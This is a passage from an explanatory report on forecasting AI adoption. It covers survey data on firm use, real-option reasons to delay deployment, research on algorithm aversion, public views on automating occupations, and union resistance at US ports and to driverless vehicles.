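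Other sources give much higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census survey but also weights firms by number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) looks at which businesses pay for AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms with a survey of individuals.

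| What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Six-survey average to October 4, 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
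| Businesses that paid for AI | September 2026 | More than half | FRED Blog |
| Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

These figures are compatible. The basic Census figure gives a five-person plumbing company the same weight as a bank, so it is right for questions about firms but poor for questions about workers. If a forecasting question specifies only that "half of businesses" will use AI by some date, it has arguably already resolved Yes on the payment data but may be years from doing so on the Census data.

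Even firms that use AI may use it little. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

Businesses have been fairly good at forecasting their own adoption. In the winter survey that Bonney and colleagues analyzed, the firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The Census figure for July 2026 was just under 22%.

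Longer forecasts are much harder because early data reveal little about the ceiling on adoption. The Census figure rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% passes 50% in late 2028 and 90% in 2033. A curve with a ceiling of 50% fits the same two points exactly but reaches only about 41% in late 2028. The two forecasts differ over how many firms will ever have a use for AI, which can't be determined from firms' 2026 records.

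### Why a firm may sensibly wait

A firm may also delay deploying AI because it expects the technology to improve. Economists use the term *real option* for the chance to invest later without being obliged to. The option is valuable when the firm can't get its money back after investing and will know more if it waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this idea to AI.

In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. If it pilots or waits, it decides later whether to deploy. AI will be better by then, but nobody knows by how much. A firm that deploys now gets only part of that improvement, because moving to newer AI may mean rebuilding the system's connections to other software and changing procedures again.

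Tewari gives an example with made-up values, treated here as millions of dollars. Deployment costs $2 million, and today's AI would earn the firm $0.8 million in the first period. The firm expects the best AI to be 1.8 times as good by the second period, but a system installed now would capture only a fifth of that gain. Including some benefit from what the staff have learned, the system would earn $1.16 million in the second period, which is worth $1.10 million today. Deploying now would therefore lose $0.10 million (0.8 + 1.10 − 2).

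A firm that waits spends nothing, and it deploys at the second date only if AI has become at least 2.5 times as good as today's, because otherwise it could not recover the cost. That is unlikely, so waiting is worth only about 0.01. A pilot costs 0.12, but the firm learns enough from it that AI about 1.7 times as good as today's would be worth deploying.

Now suppose the firm becomes more optimistic and expects AI to be 2.4 times as good:

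| Choice today | Value if AI is expected to be 1.8 times as good | Value if 2.4 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Pilot, then decide | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Deploying now has gone from a loss to a small profit, but it has fallen further behind piloting and waiting. Faster progress can make AI more valuable while also giving the firm more reason to delay installing it. Greater uncertainty also favors delay. A firm that pilots or waits can still decline to deploy if progress disappoints, so uncertainty raises the value of both options but leaves the value of deploying now unchanged.

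The result depends heavily on how easy the system is to upgrade. If the system captured 80% of the improvement instead of 20%, deploying now would be worth 0.36 in the first case and would be the best choice. An accounting firm that can swap one model for another behind the same software has little reason to wait, but a hospital that must test and approve each new version has more. Tewari only briefly discusses the risk that a firm may lose customers to competitors while it waits. Tewari's model has not yet been tested on data about real firms. Tewari works at an investment firm that specializes in AI and business software.

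If the model is roughly right, a forecaster who moves a capability date earlier should not automatically move the adoption date by the same amount. Adoption figures are also harder to interpret, because a firm that runs one small pilot can truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI, even if it is postponing the decision on whether to deploy it more widely.

### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy "over decades", as Narayanan puts it in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that each step from invention to products, users and institutions has its own speed limit, and that AI can't remove all of these limits by becoming more intelligent.

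Later steps also slow earlier ones, because developers learn from real use. *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took some twenty years to develop because their designers had to find out on real roads what could go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving, partly because much of what an organization knows isn't written down.

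A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy them and wait for a power line, but an AI developer can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor say this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they regard access as only one step. For example, before GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used the "thinking" models on any given day.

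Those who expect AI to spread quickly also cite consumer adoption. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In the United States, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at 62% in May 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users makes adoption look deeper than it is. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Personal computers were also a major purchase, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. They argue that, measured by hours of use, generative AI might well have spread more slowly than the PC.

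This is a good argument against the headline figures, but the evidence on hours is now old. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that the proportion of users who give AI a full day's worth of human work is almost ten times what it was at the start of 2026. It also reports that fewer than 1% of ordinary consumers use tools such as OpenAI's Codex, which carry out tasks on their own, compared with 17% inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. Since the technology is the same, the article concludes that adoption depends mostly on how well an organization supports it. However, OpenAI's staff are hardly typical, because many of them are programmers, for whom Codex was originally built.

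The most serious challenge to the historical comparison is that AI might help install itself. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, required people to reorganize the job around the machine. An AI agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a hospital's old computer systems, draft the safety paperwork and train the staff. That would shorten several of the delays in the English program, but someone at the hospital would still have to find time to review the work and be willing to approve it.

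AI might also be deployed without existing institutions changing, if new ones replace them. *Lab vs. Life* mentions that startups and lightly regulated countries could outcompete slower rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules, liability and the fear of public backlash to limit this. Such limits seem more plausible for hospitals than for advertising agencies, so both sides could be right about different industries.

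*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the inference from history. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI the same kind of technology as earlier ones. A slow start is weak evidence that diffusion will stay slow, because slow and fast diffusion can look alike early in an S-curve. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

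Timing the same step repeatedly would give better evidence. If AI helps to install itself, the time between signing a contract and routine use should shrink with each generation of models, even in organizations with old computers and strict rules. Researchers could test this by comparing hospitals or banks that install AI with the help of AI agents to similar ones that rely on consultants. If the technical work gets much faster but the total time barely changes, the bottleneck is approval and reorganization, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

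Hours of use and the number of business functions using AI would measure deployment better than the share of firms that have tried it. It would also help to separate growth in use within existing firms from growth in the market share of new ones, since a survey of established firms could miss new entrants that win customers from them, as Uber did.

The Census series is weak evidence for faster diffusion. AI use rose by 2.2 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, then by 5.1 points in the next five months. An ordinary logistic curve through the same endpoints would have risen by about 3.6 points in each period. But the results can move by a point from one survey to the next, and a firm that starts using AI to write its advertisements counts as much as one that rebuilds its business around AI.

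## When people prefer a human to a better algorithm

Cost, reorganization and slow approval account for much of the deployment lag, but a working system can also go unused because of algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over a more accurate algorithm. Psychologists have studied this preference mostly with simple statistical models, which beat experts at many kinds of prediction long before chatbots existed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average.

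### Watching a model make mistakes

In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants read details about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, peers' respect and early career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

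Most participants began with a practice round of 15 students. Some made their own predictions and then saw the true results, some saw only how the model had done, and some did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Participants who had watched the model and seen all its errors were much less likely to bet on it. The model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while people's own predictions missed by about 27. Yet seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when participants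 chose between the model and a stranger.

Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Some loss of confidence is reasonable after learning that the model is typically off by 23 percentiles. The people who had watched it still trusted the model about as much as they trusted themselves, but most people with equal confidence in both bet on the human.

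Betting on their own judgment instead of the algorithm's cost participants in the first experiment an average of only 40 cents out of a possible $10, and some may have found it worth that much to test themselves. A hospital that turns down a better diagnostic tool gives up far more, so the experiment is better evidence about how people react to errors than about how often institutions will reject good systems.

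A pilot shows staff how a technology fails as well as how it succeeds. If they give up on software more quickly than on a colleague who makes the same mistake, a public trial of a good but imperfect system could slow its adoption. That would complicate the usual account of diffusion, in which each adopter shows others how well a technology works.

People are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers let some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Even when only small adjustments were allowed, these participants were considerably more likely to use the algorithm, and they forecast better as a result. Human review may also reassure the people a decision affects. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues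 in which job applicants reacted better to a company when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. A forecaster should therefore expect systems that let people change or review the output to spread sooner than equally accurate systems that don't. One such system drafts tax returns that Crete's accountants then correct.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. People moved further toward the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved half of the way, so the advice has a weight of 50%.

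The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. People in Dietvorst's control group, who hadn't seen the model make any errors, also trusted it more than themselves (3.04 against 2.70). And taking advice is a smaller commitment than letting a model decide ten cases in a row, because a person can follow advice partly.

According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which draws partly on work by Logg and colleagues, aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field concerned. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that amateurs were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which suggests that aversion may be strongest among people whose judgment the algorithm would replace. Managers in hospitals and insurance companies often consult these people before buying, so a survey of the general public could make deployment look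 easier than it will be.

### Tasks, stakes and onlookers

People's reactions also depend on what the algorithm is for. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, movies and jokes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other conditions that tend to increase aversion, including emotional tasks, high-risk decisions and systems whose reasoning is hard to follow.

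*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 experimental results, explains much of this preference with two conditions. People prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and they see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. In an example from MIT Sloan (2025), where one of the researchers works, people readily use AI to forecast stock prices but hesitate to let it diagnose skin cancer, even if it is more accurate than a doctor.

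People prefer AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions hold, and prefer humans by an average of 0.50 otherwise. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating the AI would give a higher score than a random person rating the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. Preferences of this size can easily change which product wins in a competitive market, but they are far from a general refusal to use AI.

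A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, covers 440 results from 76,142 consumers and finds a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers argue that resistance changes quickly and is often an artifact of how people study it. Only 67 of the 440 results measured behavior. Most of the others measured attitudes or intentions, which are a weaker basis for forecasting adoption.

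People can also trust AI too much. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people sometimes neglect helpful systems and sometimes rely too heavily on poor ones. So it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed amount for aversion from every forecast of AI adoption.

Some people avoid AI because others can see them using it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered them a chance at a longer contract based on an evaluator's feedback. Workers followed the AI less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and they performed worse as a result. They may have trusted the AI but worried about looking lazy or unskilled. If so, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem, but a manager who openly encourages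 its use might.

### A sales call and a job interview

Two large field experiments tested how people react to a machine when real money or a real job is at stake, with opposite results.

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human. When customers didn't know the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

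Both groups heard the same chatbot, so a difference in the software's ability can't explain this drop. On these figures, the chatbot that identified itself sold about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203). That might still be profitable, because an extra automated call costs almost nothing. A firm might therefore replace its human callers even if customers strongly dislike chatbots, although it may also worry about its reputation.

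Once customers knew they were talking to a chatbot, they were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker if the chatbot identified itself later in the call or if the customer had used AI before. Far more people have talked to an AI now, so the 80% figure may overstate the effect today.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. A recruitment company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. It also told applicants that a human would review the interview and decide whether to hire them.

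| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Offers that applicants accepted | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Average willingness to recommend the company, out of 10 | 8.97 | 8.84 |
| Survey respondents who reported gender discrimination | 3.30% | 5.98% |

The differences in acceptance and in willingness to recommend the company could be due to chance. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, and 5% ended the interview because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. But 78% of applicants who made a choice picked the AI.

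Convenience probably explains part of that 78%, since the AI could interview people whenever they liked. Among remote applicants, 82% chose it. If they didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, which may have influenced their choice. Among those who had come to a recruitment office, where human recruiters asked the question, 69% chose the AI. The 69% is better evidence that many applicants didn't mind being interviewed by an AI, because those applicants had less to gain from flexible scheduling and had a human in front of them.

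Applicants whom the company assigned to an AI interview were 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The company's own recruiters had expected worse results. In a survey after the experiment, before they knew the results, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality and 48% predicted that fewer of the people hired would stay.

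The recruiters treated the AI's interviews with some caution. When they hadn't conducted an interview themselves, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. They also took longer to decide. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. This delay exceeded the time saved by faster scheduling.

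The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. The chatbot interrupted people to sell them something, while the applicants wanted the interview and knew that a human would make the decision. The technology was also years apart. A forecaster who applies a result from one setting to another may be badly wrong, even when the AI performs well and identifies itself in both.

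### Support for automating 940 occupations

Field experiments cover one job at a time. In their 2025 working paper *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to cover nearly the whole labor market by asking 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), each person rated ten occupations, first "given current capabilities" and then on the assumption that AI could outperform humans at the core tasks for much less money.

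Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley call an objection *performance-based* if it depends on how well the AI works, and *principle-based* if the person thinks using AI for the job is wrong however well it works. To measure principle-based objections, they asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that they would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing the job. By this measure, about 12% of occupations were off limits.

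The jobs in which people prefer a human even to a better algorithm include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The preference is weakest for clerks, data entry keyers and transportation planners.

If none of the off-limits occupations is among the 58%, the results divide up roughly like this:

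| Public view of automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Majority support with current AI | 30% |
| Majority support only once AI is better and much cheaper | 28% |
| No majority even then, but not off limits | 30% |
| Off limits | 12% |

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. The third row makes this look slightly too strong, because fewer than half of the 70% of occupations that lack majority support today gain it in the advanced scenario. Support may have risen in many of the others without reaching 50%, or respondents may have had other concerns, such as workers losing their jobs. The scenario also changes quality and price together, so it can't show how much either matters alone.

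The figures for single occupations are rough because each comes from only about 25 people. If half of them support automation, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The broad totals are more reliable than any one occupation's rank.

Objections based on principle reduce the number of institutions that will adopt AI, while objections based on performance mostly delay adoption. Suppose that 30 of 100 clinics use AI to take patients' medical histories, 50 don't because it makes too many mistakes, and 20 don't because they believe a person should do it. A better model that satisfies half of the clinics worried about mistakes raises adoption from 30 to 55. Even a perfect model raises it only to 80. Someone who expects every new model to win over as many clinics as the last will eventually forecast more adopters than there are willing clinics.

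Performance-based objections shrink only when people notice that performance has improved, and Dietvorst's experiments suggest that people who have seen a system fail may be slow to notice. Better AI doesn't weaken principle-based objections, but they may still fade if people get used to AI in roles that now seem wrong, or if the next generation never minds it. Predicting that requires repeated surveys of attitudes, since benchmark scores don't measure them.

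Friis and Riley also compare people's moral objections with what AI can do. Cashiers are in a "latent zone", where the public accepts automation but the technology isn't ready. For such jobs, a forecast of capability is most of what is needed to forecast adoption. School psychologists and fraud examiners are in a "moral friction zone", where AI can do much of the work but people reject its use, so a technical breakthrough may do very little to increase adoption.

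But respondents were judging whether AI *should* do a job, and employers don't need a majority of the public to agree. An objection delays deployment only if the people who object can refuse the service, go elsewhere or pressure the decision-makers.

People also accept AI for some tasks within a job but not others. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their use of generative AI. One academic would let it pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole thing, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Someone in marketing used it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, because customers have to be able to trust those. Similarly, a therapist might have AI write up her notes, while her patients would be appalled to have it run a session. AI can therefore do many of the tasks in an occupation even when people would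 not accept it doing the whole job.

### A mistake or part of the service

Whether a preference for a human is a bias depends on what the person wants. In Dietvorst's experiments, a forecaster offered participants only predictions, and accurate ones earned them money, so those who wanted the money and chose the worse forecaster made a mistake. A patient makes the same mistake if she picks a doctor over a more accurate program because she wrongly believes the doctor is more accurate. But a patient who knows the error rates may still choose the doctor because she wants a person with her when she learns that she has cancer, which the program can't provide.

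A hospital can offer a patient both a program's diagnosis and a human doctor by having the doctor explain the program's result. AI would then make the diagnosis while the number of doctors stayed the same, so a forecaster who used employment to measure adoption would miss the change.

The sales experiment is harder to classify. Customers thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable when they were told it was a chatbot, although its knowledge was the same, which looks like bias. But many people stay on the line with a human salesperson partly because it feels rude to hang up. If the disclosure freed customers from that pressure, some of the lost sales were purchases they hadn't much wanted.

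Researchers can separate mistaken beliefs from real preferences by telling people the error rates and varying the price of choosing a human. If the preference for a human disappears once people learn the error rates, it came from a belief about performance. If they know the error rates and will still pay extra for a human, they value having a human make the decision. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment that measures the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost at which people would let AI take over a decision. A person who would accept AI that is 10% better has a performance-based objection of a known size, while a person who refuses at any level of improvement objects on principle.

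Many workers still worry about how well AI performs. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 1,500 people in 104 occupations, in which 45% doubted that AI was accurate and reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% worried about a lack of human oversight. Better AI should reduce doubts about accuracy if people notice the improvement, but it could easily increase the fear of job loss.

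Anyone writing a forecasting question has to decide whether being human counts as part of the task. Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. For other work, a capability question can have judges compare results without knowing who produced them, while an adoption question should assume that customers know, at least where sellers have to tell them. The 2019 chatbot matched a proficient salesperson when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but did slightly worse than an inexperienced one when they knew.

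## Opposition from workers and professions

Workers who oppose AI can sometimes stop an employer from deploying it at all, while customers who dislike it can usually refuse it only for themselves. Workers block deployment through union contracts, laws that require a human, and professional licensing.

| Means | Who can block | For how long | What would end the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | A union whose strike the employer can't afford | Until the contract expires | Expiry, or an earlier deal between the two sides |
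| Law requiring a human, or the lack of a law permitting the machine | Legislators, a governor or an agency, often under pressure from workers | Until someone changes the law | A new law, a veto, a court ruling or a new officeholder |
| Professional licensing | Legislators and licensing boards, often on the profession's advice | Usually no fixed end | A change in the law or in the board's rules |

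### The dockworkers' strike and contract

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. Fortune (2025) reported that the truce also depended on reaching an agreement about automation by January 15. The two sides reached one a week before the deadline. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract in February, according to their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025).

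USMX's *Master Contract*, named here for the employers' group that signed it, covers ports from Maine to Texas until September 30, 2030. It has four main rules on automation:

- No terminal or container-handling machine may be "fully automated", which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction".
- No port may use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.
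- Employers may install more of the large cranes that stack containers in the yard, and people may operate them from a distance. The operator must be able to control the crane's horizontal and vertical movements. Each crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
- Before buying any other technology that affects jobs, an employer must negotiate over staffing.

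The ban on full automation may matter least, although it sounds the most sweeping. The International Transport Forum's 2021 report *Container Port Automation*, summarized in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021), found no fully automated container terminal anywhere, and none that had completely automated its ship-to-shore cranes. The consulting firm McKinsey writes about "fully automated" ports, so it must be using a looser definition. A forecasting question about such ports would have to specify which definition it uses.

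The rule about yard cranes probably costs employers more. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes equipment that needs a person only to guide a container through the last few inches. The rule lets an East Coast terminal buy advanced cranes but requires it to pay an operator for each one during normal operations. At the 2029 top rate of $63 an hour, staffing one crane for 4,000 hours a year costs $252,000 in basic wages. Better software can't remove that cost while the rule lasts, so automation is less profitable.

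If the contract doesn't ban a technology, the union can still delay it for months. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and any remaining dispute must go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days after the hearings end. The process takes up to about seven months plus the hearings, unless both sides agree to extend it, and the arbitrator's decision binds both the union and the employer.

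### Dating the obstacle without judging the technology

Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes will almost certainly not be unloading ships in Savannah, Georgia, in 2029, because the labor contract bans them. A forecaster can predict this without knowing anything about cranes. The prediction could be wrong if the two sides amended the contract, a court struck down the ban or an employer broke it, but none of these depends much on how well the cranes work.

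The ban could end when the contract expires, but it may last much longer. The previous contract, from 2018, also prohibited fully automated terminals, so that ban has already survived one renegotiation. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the next contract will allow remote ship-to-shore cranes and, if it does, a 40% chance that at least one terminal will be using them by the end of 2033. Her forecast is then 12%, and she needs an opinion about the technology and its cost only for the 40% estimate.

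To estimate the 30%, she needs to know how much pressure each side can apply, and the number of workers is a poor guide to that. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating their own contract. They guard terminal gates and make up about 2% of the workforce there. Employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The dispute wasn't reported to be about automation, but it shows how much power a small group can have at a bottleneck. Accountants striking at one firm would have less power, because its clients could go to another.

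Employers may also have little reason to fight this opposition. S&P Global notes that American ports are less automated and less productive than leading foreign ports but rarely compete with them for business. A terminal in Savannah can therefore employ more crane operators than one in Rotterdam without losing much cargo to it.

A union may also agree to automation in exchange for a share of the gains. According to Hansa, port employers elsewhere have shared them with workers through higher wages or early retirement. An employer that expects large savings can afford to offer more, so the technology's capability affects the next contract, even though it has little effect under the present one.

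### What ports abroad reveal

The ten largest American container ports all use some automation, such as gates that identify trucks electronically. But GAO found in 2023 that only four had automated equipment for moving containers, compared with nine of the ten foreign ports it examined.

Unions don't account for the whole difference between American and foreign ports. GAO picked the foreign ports from the world's 21 busiest, and size favors automation because the equipment is expensive. One person in the industry told GAO that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to have a chance of recovering its investment. Most American ports handle fewer. A few operators and port authorities said recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be near the end of its life.

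Most of the American port officials and terminal operators GAO interviewed said labor affected decisions about automation. A few operators had decided against automated equipment because they expected union resistance or worried about harming their workers. Interviews like these can't establish how many more ports would have automated without unions.

Automation is also rare worldwide. In 2021 about 53 terminals were automated to some degree, with around 4% of global capacity. On the US West Coast, where dockworkers have a different union and contract, a terminal first introduced automated cargo equipment in 2014. By 2023 only three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had any, according to the UCLA Labor Center (2023). If the East Coast ban ended in 2030, most terminals there might still use conventional cranes years later.

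Experts also disagree about which ports suit automation. People in the industry told GAO that it works well at ports that mostly move containers from one ship to another, because that is simpler than loading trucks and trains. The International Transport Forum reached the opposite conclusion, because traffic at such ports rises and falls more sharply and people are more flexible than machines. American ports mostly send containers inland, so they are good candidates for automation only if the Forum is right.

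### Does automation make ports more productive?

Critics of the contract, such as the think tank American Action Forum, argue that limits on automation keep American ports slow and expensive, and that consumers pay for it. They assume that automated ports work better, which many studies dispute.

In a 2017 McKinsey survey, people in the industry thought automation could cut operating costs by 25% to 55% and raise productivity by 10% to 35%. According to APM Research Lab's account of the survey, costs had actually fallen by 15% to 35%, but productivity had also fallen, by 7% to 15%. A later review by CENIT, a Spanish transport research center, also found lower productivity so far, although ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals* notes that the researchers expect better technology to solve the problem. Two terminal operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still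 slower than conventional equipment after several years. Others said that rain or fog can block a crane's sensors when a person in the cab could still see.

The Pacific Maritime Association (2022), which represents West Coast port employers, published a much more favorable study. It found that the automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 44% more containers *per acre* than the others. Automated cranes can achieve this even if they are slower, because they can stack containers higher and closer together. That may help a port that has run out of land a great deal, but a port with plenty of land may gain little to offset the slower cranes.

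*The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) compared 20 ports around the Mediterranean and found no sign that more automated ports were more efficient; the association was slightly negative. This is weak evidence about the effect of automated cranes, because the sample is small and the automation score also counted things like taking part in sustainability projects. Busy ports may also differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

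The evidence about jobs also depends on what one counts. In the employers' study, paid hours rose by 31.5% at the automated terminals between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the others. SupplyChainBrain describes a study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union, which concluded that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 650. The two studies could both be right. If a terminal handles 50% more cargo with 12% less labor per container, its paid hours rise by 32% (1.5 × 0.88), but handling the same cargo by the old methods would have taken even more hours.

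The dockworkers were not clearly blocking a large improvement in productivity, at least with the equipment of the 2010s. Much of the evidence is too old to show how well cranes will work in 2030.

### Driverless trucks and taxis

In 2023 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained human safety operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The state senate passed it 36 to 2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill the next year. Someone who predicted from the senate vote alone that the bill would become law would have been wrong, because the governor's decision mattered more.

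In 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that let companies apply to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV on August 5. Teamsters California (2026) accused the DMV of getting around its legal duties and presented the case as a matter of public safety. The union also says about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026).

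The lawsuit did not immediately stop the state from approving truck tests. Later that month, the developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to get permission, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). R Street Institute's opinion piece *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union prospered in the past by adapting to new technology and is now obstructing it.

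Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the choice of his successor may matter more than the lawsuit. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, describes the dispute as a potential challenge for the next governor, who will have to balance workers' concerns against the technology industry's wishes. If that governor is willing to sign a bill requiring human operators, the chance of driverless trucks in California could fall sharply even as the trucks improve.

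In Massachusetts, drivers succeeded without a new law. Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to include a provision legalizing driverless taxi services such as Waymo in an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in spring 2026 after objections from labor groups, including a union that represents more than 70,000 drivers for apps like Uber, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, which relies on *Boston Globe* reporting. The state's economic development secretary said only that it was essential to hear from labor, employers and others, so the unions may not have been the whole reason.

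Massachusetts and California differ in what happens if nobody acts. In Massachusetts the companies wanted a law that would clearly allow them to operate, so opponents only had to keep that provision out of a bill. In California an agency has already made operation possible, so opponents have to win in court or get a new law past the governor. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes several states now writing rules for driverless trucks. A forecaster should check what happens by default in each state before counting votes. Waymo already carries passengers in other states, so its absence from Massachusetts is poor evidence that its cars can't drive themselves.

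### Writers, therapists and nurses

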